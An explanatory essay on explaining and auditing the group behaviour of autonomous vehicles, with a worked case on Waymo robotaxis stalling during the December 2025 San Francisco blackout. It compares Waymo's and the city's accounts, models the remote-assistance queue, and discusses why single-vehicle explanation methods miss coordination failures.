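# Explaining and auditing the collective decisions of autonomous vehicles

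## What a collective driving decision is and who has to account for it

In an autonomous vehicle, a computer uses sensor data to steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver. Much of the work on explaining these vehicles has looked at them one at a time, which is enough for many purposes. But when several share a road, some outcomes depend on what they all do at the same moment, such as which of two cars goes first through a gap or whether a junction clears. Such an outcome is a collective decision, even if no person or program set out to make it.

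In October 2026, a bystander in Austin, Texas, filmed three robotaxis (driverless taxis) stuck on a narrow street: a Waymo, a Zoox from Amazon's robotaxi company, and a Tesla Cybercab. According to the Chinese news report *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (凤凰网, 2026), parked cars lined both sides, the Waymo kept edging forward, and the Cybercab backed up to make room and moved back and forth several times without getting anywhere. Cars from different companies had no way to send each other messages. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) adds that developers had trained these vehicles to cope with erratic human drivers, but that robotaxis are erratic in a different way. The video can't show why the cars moved as they did.

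Each car in that street is an agent, meaning one decision-maker in the system; a drone or a traffic-signal controller can be an agent too. An agent's policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes a policy as $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ given $h_i$, its own history of observations and actions. The joint policy is the policies of all the agents taken together. When they act separately, the probability of any combination of actions is a product:

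$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

A toy case with invented numbers shows why the product matters. Two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one. Each independently waits with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. Both wait 81 times in 100, both go once, and exactly one goes in the other 18. A tester who watched either car alone would probably call it cautious and approve it. Changing the probability can't fully solve this, because if two identical cars choose independently, exactly one will go at most 50 times in 100, when each is equally likely to wait or go. To do better, the cars need something that distinguishes them, such as a message or a rule that gives priority to the car going uphill.

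Emergent behaviour is a pattern at the level of the group that no single agent's policy specifies. In 2024, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* that Waymos in a San Francisco parking lot were waking the neighbours at night by honking at each other. The company told CBS News that it had recently added a feature that sounds the horn when another car reverses too close. Every horn worked as designed, but the company said it had not foreseen how often this would happen in its own lots. *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, states that one cannot *always* infer a system's behaviour from its individual agents. Sometimes one can, and anyone who had considered two dozen of these cars parking together might have predicted the honking.

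### How vehicles come to act as a group

In most robotaxi fleets, the vehicles run copies of one policy and do not negotiate with each other. Waymo's (2020) safety report describes each vehicle working out for itself where it is, what surrounds it, what will happen next and what to do. On that description, another Waymo is one more object whose path the software has to predict. This kind of group has the most cars on the road and the most public evidence about it. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

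Cars that run the same software share its faults. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April it happened five more times. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* recounts that the whole fleet was recalled as a result. Running the same software also doesn't guarantee that the cars will get past each other. On 6 December 2025 three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). In KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, the company said that two of the cars had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn and the third could not get through.

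Vehicles can also exchange messages by radio, with each other or with roadside equipment. In a platoon, vehicles can follow one another closely because each receives the speed and braking of those ahead. In cooperative merging, cars use messages to settle which one takes which gap. Truck makers have tested platoons on public roads, but *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 400 publications on this kind of driving and found the evaluation concentrated in simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests.

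A central dispatcher links vehicles without steering them. It assigns cars to riders, which affects which cars end up on the same street. Any robotaxi service has to make these assignments somehow, so a Waymo is a member of a dispatched fleet as well as a copy of a shared policy. The effects appear in fleet totals. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, and that nearly half its miles carried no passenger. Studying how one car changes lanes would not explain the share of empty miles.

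Traffic signals form groups too. For decades, cities have used signals that adapt to traffic, but networks of signals that learn their timing, where each junction's choices affect the traffic reaching the next, are mostly a research subject. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Donatus, Ter and Udekwe, 2025) lists the gap between simulation and real roads among the problems that still hinder deployment. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for measuring that gap, covers 33 kinds of mismatch on 10 simulated road networks from five real locations, and describes the field as moving toward real-world use.

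Groups of drones are harder to classify. Drone light shows are routine, but a ground computer plans the flight paths beforehand, so the drones themselves decide little. The methods in this field fit drones that divide a task among themselves in flight better. Research on explaining the decisions of such drones has mainly used simulated teams, for example in search and rescue.

### Whether a joint policy exists anywhere

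Many methods for explaining groups start from multi-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect more. With several learners, each one's reward depends on the actions of the others, which are also changing. In the cooperative version Amato describes, every agent acts at each step on its own partial view of the world, and the team receives one shared reward.

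Developers can centralise both the training and the driving, so that one program takes in every vehicle's observations and chooses every vehicle's action. An auditor could in principle open that program and find the joint policy. But central control rarely suits a road, partly because there are too many joint actions. Ten cars with five possible actions each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that central control assumes instant and unlimited communication, which real systems can hardly provide.

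The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a long technical text, calls the dominant approach for cooperating agents. In its common form it works like this:

1. In a simulator, each agent picks an action using only its own observation.
2. A separate network, the critic, receives the full state of the simulated world and everybody's actions, and estimates how good that combination is, $Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$.
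3. Training shifts each agent's policy toward actions that the critic rates higher.
4. When training ends, the developers remove the critic and install the individual policies in the vehicles.

(Another family of methods builds the team's value out of one value per agent, and keeps only the per-agent parts for driving.)

After step 4, no single file contains the joint policy, which exists only as the product in the formula above. To see it, an auditor has to collect all the policies and run them together in some scenario. The critic is the only component that scored the vehicles' actions jointly, so an auditor might reasonably ask the developer to keep it. It would be of limited use, though, because it rates actions rather than choosing them, and its ratings reflect the simulator it was trained in.

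If the agents also train separately, there is no central component to keep. The Austin case is harder still because the three cars had a joint policy in the mathematical sense, but its parts belonged to three competitors. A single-company fleet is easier because one copy of the software represents what every car runs, but such a fleet did not necessarily learn to drive as a team. Waymo's 2020 report describes modules for perception, prediction and planning, but no shared team reward.

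### Kinds of explanation

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) treats an explanation as information that gives somebody an understandable reason for an outcome. A local explanation covers part of a vehicle's behaviour, such as why the Cybercab reversed when it did. A global explanation covers the whole policy, including how the Cybercab behaves on narrow streets and everywhere else. Explanations also differ by the question they answer. "Why did you stop?" is a request for the facts, "why did you not reverse?" is a request for a contrast with something that didn't happen, and "what would you have done if the Waymo had waited?" is a request for a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one thing been different. In the paper's survey of the driving literature, contrastive, counterfactual and global explanations were all rare, though they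 would help anyone investigating a deadlock.

Developers can make a driving policy readable by design, say as a small decision tree that a person can follow from observation to action, or they can leave it opaque and explain its decisions afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. Post-hoc methods don't change the driving software, which makes them attractive for vehicles already in service, but their explanations may not match what the software did. Omeiza and colleagues raise this worry about methods built on driving datasets that contain video of the road but no record of the vehicle's internal state.

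Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, offer post hoc explanations for teams in which every agent has its own policy. They note that earlier methods for summarising behaviour assume a single policy as input. This limitation becomes serious when explaining the behaviour of a group.

### Audit, oversight and the people who need answers

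An audit is an examination of what a system did or would do, carried out against stated criteria by someone who does not run the system. It may take months. Human oversight is people's ability to understand a system while it runs and to change or stop what it does, and they may have only seconds to act. In the Phoenix case, Waymo's own Field Safety Committee began reviewing the construction-zone events on 20 April 2026 and restricted freeway driving. This was oversight of a fleet but not an audit, because the company was examining itself.

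Explaining and auditing both depend on somebody being answerable. Omeiza and colleagues, following the political scientist Richard Mulgan, hold that accountability differs from responsibility in two ways: it requires an explanation, and several parties cannot share it. This definition is hard to apply to a collective decision. In Austin, no company could account for the deadlock, although each could account for its own car. Omeiza and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, developers, auditors and insurers among the people who need explanations, but leave out the staff who run a fleet and the fire crews whose way it blocks. Those omissions make sense for a single car, but at least five kinds of people need an account of a group's decision, and they need different ones.

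An accident investigator needs to reconstruct a particular event. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, poses the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone and there are no witnesses. The investigator needs to know what the car observed and which road rules it acted on. If two cars were involved, the investigator needs this information from both, timed on a common clock, along with what each car's software predicted the other would do.

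A regulator cares less about a single event than about whether it will recur in every vehicle with the same software, and whether the fleet meets the rules. The recall notice in the Phoenix case gives a fleet-level explanation. It describes the circumstances in which the fault appears and says that the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

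A fleet operator needs to know what is happening now. Waymo (2024) describes remote assistance, in which staff respond to a vehicle's requests for help without driving it. They can watch its cameras live, see a 3D picture of what its software has detected, and rewind. This gives them a good view of a single car, for example one facing an unusual arrangement of cones. The operator also has to know how many cars are waiting for help and which to free first. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this task exceeded Waymo's capacity during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

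Emergency services need to know which vehicles are in the way, whether those vehicles are about to move, how to move them by hand and whom to call. They have little use for details of how a driving policy works internally. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* reports that company staff and the fire department took several hours to remove Waymos that were blocking traffic with dead batteries.

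Passengers get the least explanation. Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* warn riders that the car is cautious and may brake more suddenly than a human driver would, and tell them they can call support from the car or the app. The warning is a one-sentence global explanation. A rider whose robotaxi has stopped behind two others wants a local one: why the car is not moving, how long that will last, and whether it is safe to get out and walk.

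## A worked case: robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions or in traffic lanes and stayed there. One resident of the Mission District told Fortune that five were crowding the junction outside his apartment. Waymo suspended its service early that evening.

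Outsiders know more about this jam than about most because the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies to carry paying passengers in driverless cars, asked about it. In January 2026 one of its judges sent out questions about how many vehicles had stopped, for how long and why. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported on 9 January that Waymo was still reviewing the event. The company answered three weeks later in a filing (Waymo, 2026). The city replied on 13 February in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which was also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments. Waymo and the city had little reason to favor each other's account, so the points on which they agree are fairly reliable.

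### From noon to midnight

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases the software also requests confirmation from a remote assistance worker that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the week of the blackout, that it had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

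The table puts the two filings side by side.

| Time | Waymo's account | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some signals are already dark. For the first few hours the cars cross them without notable trouble. | |
| 2:20 pm | | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic. Firefighters move it so that other units can get in. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts bringing some cars back because its own facilities have lost power. | Dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. |
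| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation climb well above normal and answers slow down. | |
| 5:14 pm | | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled Waymo stops it on the way, and staff call the hotline at 5:28. |
| 5:32 pm | | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sends robotaxi companies the first of two messages to avoid the area. A Waymo blocks one of the fire units. A dispatcher calls the hotline at 5:43 and is still on hold at 5:53. |
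| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up parking and recalling its cars. | Staff call again to ask when a Waymo team will reach the car blocking the ambulance. |
| 6–8 pm | | Reports of robotaxi incidents reach their peak. |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

The two columns differ on the early afternoon. Waymo dates the trouble from about 5 pm, but one of its cars was in the way of a fire crew at the substation at 2:20, and dispatchers were on the phone to the company from roughly 3 pm. The accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because Waymo's statement is about crossing dark signals and the car at the substation may have stopped for some other reason. Still, an auditor who took the starting time from Waymo's filing would miss more than two and a half hours in which something was already going wrong.

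Suspending the service at 5:55 stopped new rides but didn't clear the streets. Cars on their way to a depot presumably still had to cross dark junctions, and stuck cars stayed where they were until someone dealt with them. This may be why the city's reports peaked after the suspension, although people also report things late.

### Stops, cars and complaints

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent some time in the blacked-out area. They logged 1,593 stoppage events, the CPUC's term for stops of 120 seconds or more in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. The average was about 1.9 per car, but Waymo did not show how the stops were spread across the fleet. In over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself. In the others, people had to retrieve the car manually. After a public hearing on 2 March 2026, the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, put the number of retrievals at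 63 or more.

Waymo cautions that dark signals did not cause all of these stops. The total may include cars held up by erratic drivers, general congestion, or another stationary vehicle. Waymo also says that not every car that got help needed it, and concludes that the figure does not indicate the company's effect on traffic. The caution is fair, but the stationary vehicle in front may well have been another Waymo, in which case the stop belongs in the count.

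The city found 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. It compiled the count from calls to 911 and 311 (the city's non-emergency line), fire department leaders and transit operators, counting duplicate reports once. A quarter of the incidents involved more than one robotaxi. In seven, a Waymo blocked a vehicle of Muni, the city's transit service, and one Muni vehicle was delayed 41 minutes. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, which took a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

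SFMTA warns that these figures are too low, because staff in an emergency put the response ahead of paperwork and transit controllers mentioned more incidents aloud than anyone wrote down. There is some support for this: Waymo said it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved one of its cars by hand, while the city had records of at least four. The city also admits that it can't cleanly separate the harm done by the robotaxis from that done by the outage. Its 911 operators took 3,978 calls that day, against an average of 2,785, and the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis.

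The figures of 1,593 and 42 can both be right, since most two-minute stops don't prompt anyone to call. A worse problem is that SFCTA and a state legislator apparently counted stops as cars. SFCTA's summary of the hearing refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. The legislator spoke of over a thousand in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters.

### What each car's log would show

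Suppose an investigator pulls the log of one Waymo that stood at a dark junction for six minutes at half past five. If the company's description of its software is accurate, the log would record that the car detected a dark signal, could not determine whether it was safe to go, sent a request, waited, received an answer and drove on. The car had a sound reason to stop, because waiting is usually better than guessing when it is uncertain. The logs of the other stopped cars would probably look the same.

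The figures for single crossings also look good. Waymo counted more than 7,000 successful crossings of dark signals that Saturday. Even if all 1,593 stoppages had happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no stoppage.

The trouble came from the software and the remote assistants that the cars shared. Because they ran the same software, many of them needed help at the same kind of junction during the same hour. Human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, but they decide for themselves when to cross. The Waymos' requests went to one pool of remote assistants, and when the assistants fell behind, each car's wait depended on how many other requests there were. Meanwhile, some of the waiting cars were standing in the road, where they held up other traffic, including other Waymos.

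In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith drew this last point from pictures of the jam. He suggested that if robotaxis are blocking robotaxis, staff may have to free particular cars before others, which may be difficult when the company's approach treats each vehicle as independent. For example, car A might be at the stop line with car B right behind it. If an assistant answers B first, B still can't move. Answering A frees both cars, but an assistant who sees only B's cameras and B's request may not know that A is also a Waymo in the same queue.

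Within days of the event, Smith suggested several possible causes, which he labelled as speculation: the mobile network had failed, the cars had rejected the assistants' recommendations, or the company had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once there were too many. Waymo's filing fits an overload best, because the company describes answers that came late. It is still unclear whether poor sorting made the overload worse.

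Philip Koopman, the safety researcher, reached a similar view from outside the company. He told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles started having issues. Waymo took 55 minutes to do so by its own account of when the issues started, or more than three and a half hours counting from the car at the substation.

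Part of the problem lay in the design of the individual car. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle seeks when it cannot continue its trip, needs a minimum standard. A vehicle that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably should not count as fully handling its own fallback. During the blackout, a car that pulled over to wait for an answer from staff would have made its passenger late without blocking an ambulance. Where a car waits is part of its own design, but the jam spread across part of the city because hundreds of cars with that design were all waiting on the same staff.

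### A queue that outgrows its staff

Waymo has not published how many assistants were on duty, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to deal with a request. Together they clear 40 requests a minute. On a normal evening 30 arrive each minute, and nobody waits long. Then the lights go out and 50 arrive each minute. The backlog $B$ after $t$ minutes, and the wait $W$ in minutes for a car that joins the queue at that point, are

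$$B(t) = (50 - 40)\,t = 10t, \qquad W(t) = \frac{B(t)}{40} = \frac{t}{4}$$

After eight minutes, 80 cars are in the queue and a new request waits 120 seconds, which is already long enough for a stoppage event. After 30 minutes, 300 cars are in the queue and a new request waits seven and a half minutes.

Each assistant still takes 30 seconds per request, so a manager who monitors handling times would see nothing unusual. The queue grows because demand is a quarter above capacity, and five more assistants would be enough to hold it steady.

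Recovery is slow as well. If arrivals drop back to 30 a minute after half an hour, the staff shrink the backlog by only 10 a minute and need another half hour to clear it. With these numbers, each minute of delay in noticing the surge adds two minutes to the episode.

A real queue would grow less regularly. A car that is already waiting can't send a second request about the next junction, which slows the growth, but a car stuck behind it may also send a request, which speeds it up. Which effect is stronger depends on how close together the cars are, so the same number of robotaxis might cope when spread over a whole city and jam when concentrated in a few neighbourhoods.

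### Waymo's fixes and the rules since

Waymo reported two changes that correspond to terms in this model. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dead traffic signals rise suddenly, so they can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A Waymo product director told the March hearing that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at a dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

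This removes a human check along with the queue. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how often assistants used to keep a car from making a mistake, and neither filing includes that figure. Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a form of triage for operational problems. It declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it had for the size of its fleet, or when it would add capacity. Without the staffing figures, nobody outside the company can work out whether its operators could keep up with requests next time.

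Both fixes are also specific to power cuts. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after the fireworks in the Presidio, a large San Francisco park, and some ran out of power and needed towing. An alert that counts requests about dead signals might not have gone off. Mayor Daniel Lurie linked that night with the blackout in a letter to the state's transportation secretary. His demands included proof that robotaxi systems can handle large incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

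In November 2026, several robotaxis caused jams on flooded streets before Waymo paused its service on the 18th, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that five days later Waymo announced another pause before a storm arrived. Pausing in advance is close to what Koopman had recommended, and it works for any cause that someone can forecast, which excludes a substation fire.

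The rules have changed too. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, approved new regulations on 28 April 2026. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) traces part of them to Assembly Bill 1777, which predates the blackout. Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. On 20 December, a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city's first message about the Grant Avenue fire. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that companies must also clear their vehicles from an active emergency zone within two minutes of an order.

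The 30-second rule covers calls from people but not requests from cars, so a company could comply with it and still have a queue like the one above. From 1 July 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), police officers may also issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, but each notice deals with only one vehicle. The provision that comes closest to regulating the cars as a group, quoted by the trucking site CDLLife, allows the DMV to restrict a company's fleet size, as well as where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. San Francisco's taxi workers, in a filing by SFTWA, wanted regulators to go further and limit the number of robotaxis for the foreseeable future. The city asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and are tested in joint exercises.

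The CPUC, which had asked the original questions, has done less. San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout when it objected to Waymo's planned expansion, fearing that stalled cars would block its trolley tracks. In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), dated 14 August, staff replied that the DMV is responsible for safe operation on public roads, and approved the expansion. They had asked Waymo in May how it protects riders during major disruptions, and found its answer responsive. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision dated 4 September in the commission's own rulemaking, covers exemptions, suspended permits, disclosure of operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles. It does not cover disaster planning, which the city had asked the commission to take up early.

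The legislature went further with Senate Bill 1246. *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) describes it as setting statewide emergency response standards for remote operators and for local technicians who attend incidents. The bill became law on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). It requires operators to keep data on staffing and response times, two of the quantities needed to put real numbers into the queue, and to give that data to the DMV.

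### How to write an audit question about a group

A question about a group has to specify an event, a boundary, a time window and a comparison. The blackout shows how much the answer depends on each of these choices.

The event should be something that only the group can do, such as "more than 50 Waymos stood in traffic lanes at the same moment, waiting for an answer", rather than "a car stopped". This definition also reflects how concentrated the stops were, which the total number of stops does not. Spread evenly over 11 hours, 1,593 stops would be about 145 an hour, which people in the city might barely notice. The same number packed into two hours and a few dozen junctions would severely disrupt traffic.

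The boundary defines which vehicles, people and equipment are part of the question. It should include the remote assistants, the retrieval crews and the hotline as well as the 829 cars, because the delay arose among the staff who answered the cars. If the same assistants were also serving other cities that evening, it should include the requests from those cities too. The geographic area also needs to be clear. SFMTA pointed out that Waymo had not identified the "outage area" to which its figures apply.

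Waymo used a window of noon to 11 pm and the city used 2 pm to midnight, so their totals don't cover the same hours. An audit's time window should start before the first sign of trouble, to catch warnings that somebody could have acted on, and run until the last car is out of the way. An audit limited to the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension would leave out the car at the substation and the evening peak.

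Choosing a fair comparison is the hardest part. The previous Saturday, which the city used, is a natural choice, and 42 against six is a big difference, but on a normal Saturday the traffic lights work and the fleet isn't under strain. The fire department's calls also rose 58% above average, and robotaxis can hardly explain much of that. Comparing the Waymos with human-driven cars at the same dark junctions, or with Waymos in the smaller outages that the company says it handled well, would be more informative. Waymo gave no stoppage count for an ordinary Saturday, so the filings don't show how many of the 1,593 stoppages the blackout added.

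A usable question combining these parts might read: *Between noon on 20 December 2025 and the removal of the last stranded car, why were so many more Waymos stopped in traffic lanes at once in the blacked-out area than in earlier, smaller outages, given the requests the cars sent and the staff available to answer them?* An auditor needs records from both the cars and the assistance desk to answer it.

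People tend to first ask a simpler question, which is why this Waymo stood here for seven and a half minutes. In the invented queue, a car that sends its request in the first minute gets an answer almost at once, while a car that sends one in the thirtieth minute waits seven and a half minutes, although both detected the same thing and followed the same rule. The second car's log records the length of the wait, but the cause is the 300 requests ahead of it, which are in other cars' logs. Removing any one of those requests would have shortened the wait by 1.5 seconds, so an investigator who checked the 300 cars one by one would reasonably conclude that none of them had caused the delay.

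## Why explaining each vehicle does not explain the group

Better tools for explaining each car would not have helped that investigator much. Many tools already exist, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. But Boggess and colleagues point out that most earlier work on explaining reinforcement learning deals with a single agent.

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. Everything outside the agent goes into $p$, including the road, the weather and the other drivers. Suppose there is one other car, and both cars can see the whole state. Then the first car faces

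$$p_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

If the second car gets new software, $\pi_2$ changes and so does $p_1$, even though the road and the first car stay the same. Researchers call such a world non-stationary, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) lists this among the difficulties for existing explanations of policies. The problem arises when the second car's policy changes, or when an analyst estimated $p_1$ in different traffic. It does not arise when the second car merely reacts under a fixed policy, such as braking whenever someone cuts in, because that policy is already part of $p_1$.

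### Four single-agent methods in traffic

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that influenced a decision. In one version Saulières describes, software blurs a small patch of the image, runs the policy again and measures how much the output changes, then repeats this across the image. Feature attribution estimates the influence of named inputs, such as speed or the length of a gap. One tool, SHAP, divides the output among the inputs according to each one's average effect. Another, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the policy's behaviour near the situation in question.

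Suppose a car merges with probability 0.80, but with probability 0.95 when the analyst blurs out its neighbour. The difference shows that the neighbour affected the decision, but not whether the neighbour was about to yield, because the method changes one input to one policy and doesn't simulate how the traffic would respond. *MACIE* (2025), a paper on explaining collective behaviour, likewise objects that saliency maps do not answer counterfactual questions. The altered scene may also be unrealistic. Drivers adjust to each other, so changing one car's speed while keeping every gap around it the same can produce traffic that rarely occurs.

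Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) are more optimistic in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that analysts can study each agent in a group independently, using existing methods, and suggest comparing what different agents perceive. This might help with a deadlock. If the maps for two cars show that neither policy gave any weight to the other car, the investigator has a good lead, but it comes from comparing the two maps.

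Policy summaries describe a car's general habits. Some consist of selected clips. Others group situations into a few abstract states, such as "waiting to merge" and "merged", and give the probability of moving from one to another. Those probabilities depend on how other vehicles behave as well as on the car's policy. For example, a waiting car might merge within five seconds 90% of the time among human drivers who make room, but only 40% of the time among copies of itself. The car's software is the same in both cases, and an auditor who received only the first summary would have no reason to expect the second. A decision tree that imitates the policy avoids this problem because it maps observations to actions and doesn't model the traffic, but this also means it can't show whether the merge clears.

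Reward decomposition splits the car's estimate of future reward into parts that people can read, such as progress, safety and comfort:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c = Q_c(s,\text{go}) - Q_c(s,\text{wait})$$

Suppose, for example, that the differences are +5 for progress, −2 for safety and −1 for comfort. Going then scores 2 higher than waiting, so the car goes. Each $Q_c$ is an average over possible futures in which the other cars behave as they did in training. If the neighbouring cars then get software that yields less often, the true safety difference might be −6, which makes going worse than waiting by 2. The decomposition would still correctly explain why the car went, since the car's policy relied on the old estimates, but it would not explain why going turned out badly.

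If ten cars share one reward for clearing a junction, splitting it into progress and safety doesn't show how much each car contributed. *MACIE* notes that methods that split rewards this way do not extend naturally to collective rewards.

Saulières found only 11 works on one-agent counterfactuals, which come in two forms. In the first, an analyst looks for a situation close to the real one in which the agent would have acted differently. The results are sometimes odd. In one example from the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, the software produced an alternative scene without Ms. Pac-Man. In the second form, the analyst replaces an action, lets the agent's policy continue from there and compares the rewards.

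Changing one car's action in a replay requires an assumption about how the other cars would have responded. Suppose car A waited and car B went. If the analyst makes A go and replays B's recorded path, the cars collide, and A's decision to wait looks essential. But B might have braked if A had gone, and the recording is weak evidence either way because it only shows what B did when A waited. Changing one car at a time also misleads when several cars were each enough to block the road, because removing any one of them leaves it blocked. This matters most when someone has to divide the blame.

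### Two cars at a merge

Even perfect versions of these tools would miss how the vehicles' decisions relate to each other. Suppose two cars repeatedly meet at a merge with room for one, and each goes half the time. They might be coordinated, so that exactly one goes every time, or they might choose independently.

| Outcome | Coordinated | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B waits | 50% | 25% |
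| B goes, A waits | 50% | 25% |
| Both go | 0% | 25% |
| Both wait | 0% | 25% |
| *How often A goes* | *50%* | *50%* |
| *How often B goes* | *50%* | *50%* |

Each car goes exactly as often in the coordinated pair as in the independent pair, yet the coordinated pair never clash, while the independent pair clash or stall half the time.

A closer look at car A need not reveal how it coordinates. Suppose each car receives a random 0 or 1 by radio and goes if it gets a 1. In the coordinated world, one coin toss sets both cars' digits, which are always opposite. In the independent world, a separate coin toss sets each car's digit. Car A has the same policy and the same mix of inputs in both worlds. In both, its saliency map would highlight the digit, and the counterfactual explanation would be that A would have waited if the digit had been 0. An estimate of future reward could differ between the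 worlds, but only because training had built B's behaviour into the estimate.

Many worlds, not just two, are consistent with each car going half the time. Let $x$ be the share of encounters in which both cars go. Both must then wait in an equal share $x$, and exactly one goes in the remaining $1 - 2x$. Any $x$ from 0 to ½ is possible. At ½, the cars always do the same thing, so every encounter is a clash or a stall.

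Telling the worlds apart requires a record of both cars' choices in the same encounters. If the cars choose independently, the chance that exactly one goes in each of ten encounters is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. Ten joint records would therefore nearly settle whether the cars are coordinated or independent, but even a million records of A's choices alone would not help.

Real cars have cameras, so A's log would often record whether B moved too. But it would contain nothing about B's reasons.

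### Other obstacles

A car also acts on an incomplete view. If a parked van hides B from A's sensors, an accurate explanation of A's decision will leave out the car that mattered most. Boggess and colleagues describe a related problem with timing. Without a common clock, each agent's record shows the order of its own tasks, but often not whether another agent finished its task before or after them. That makes it hard to tell which agents were cooperating with each other.

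Policies trained together can also come to fit each other in arbitrary ways. In one training run, the cars might learn that the car on the left goes first, and in another, that the car on the right does. Either convention works, and an explanation of either would sound sensible. But when two cars from different runs meet at a merge, both go if each is on the side its own convention favours, and both wait if they swap sides. They fail every time, even though an inspector who examined either car alone would find nothing wrong with it.

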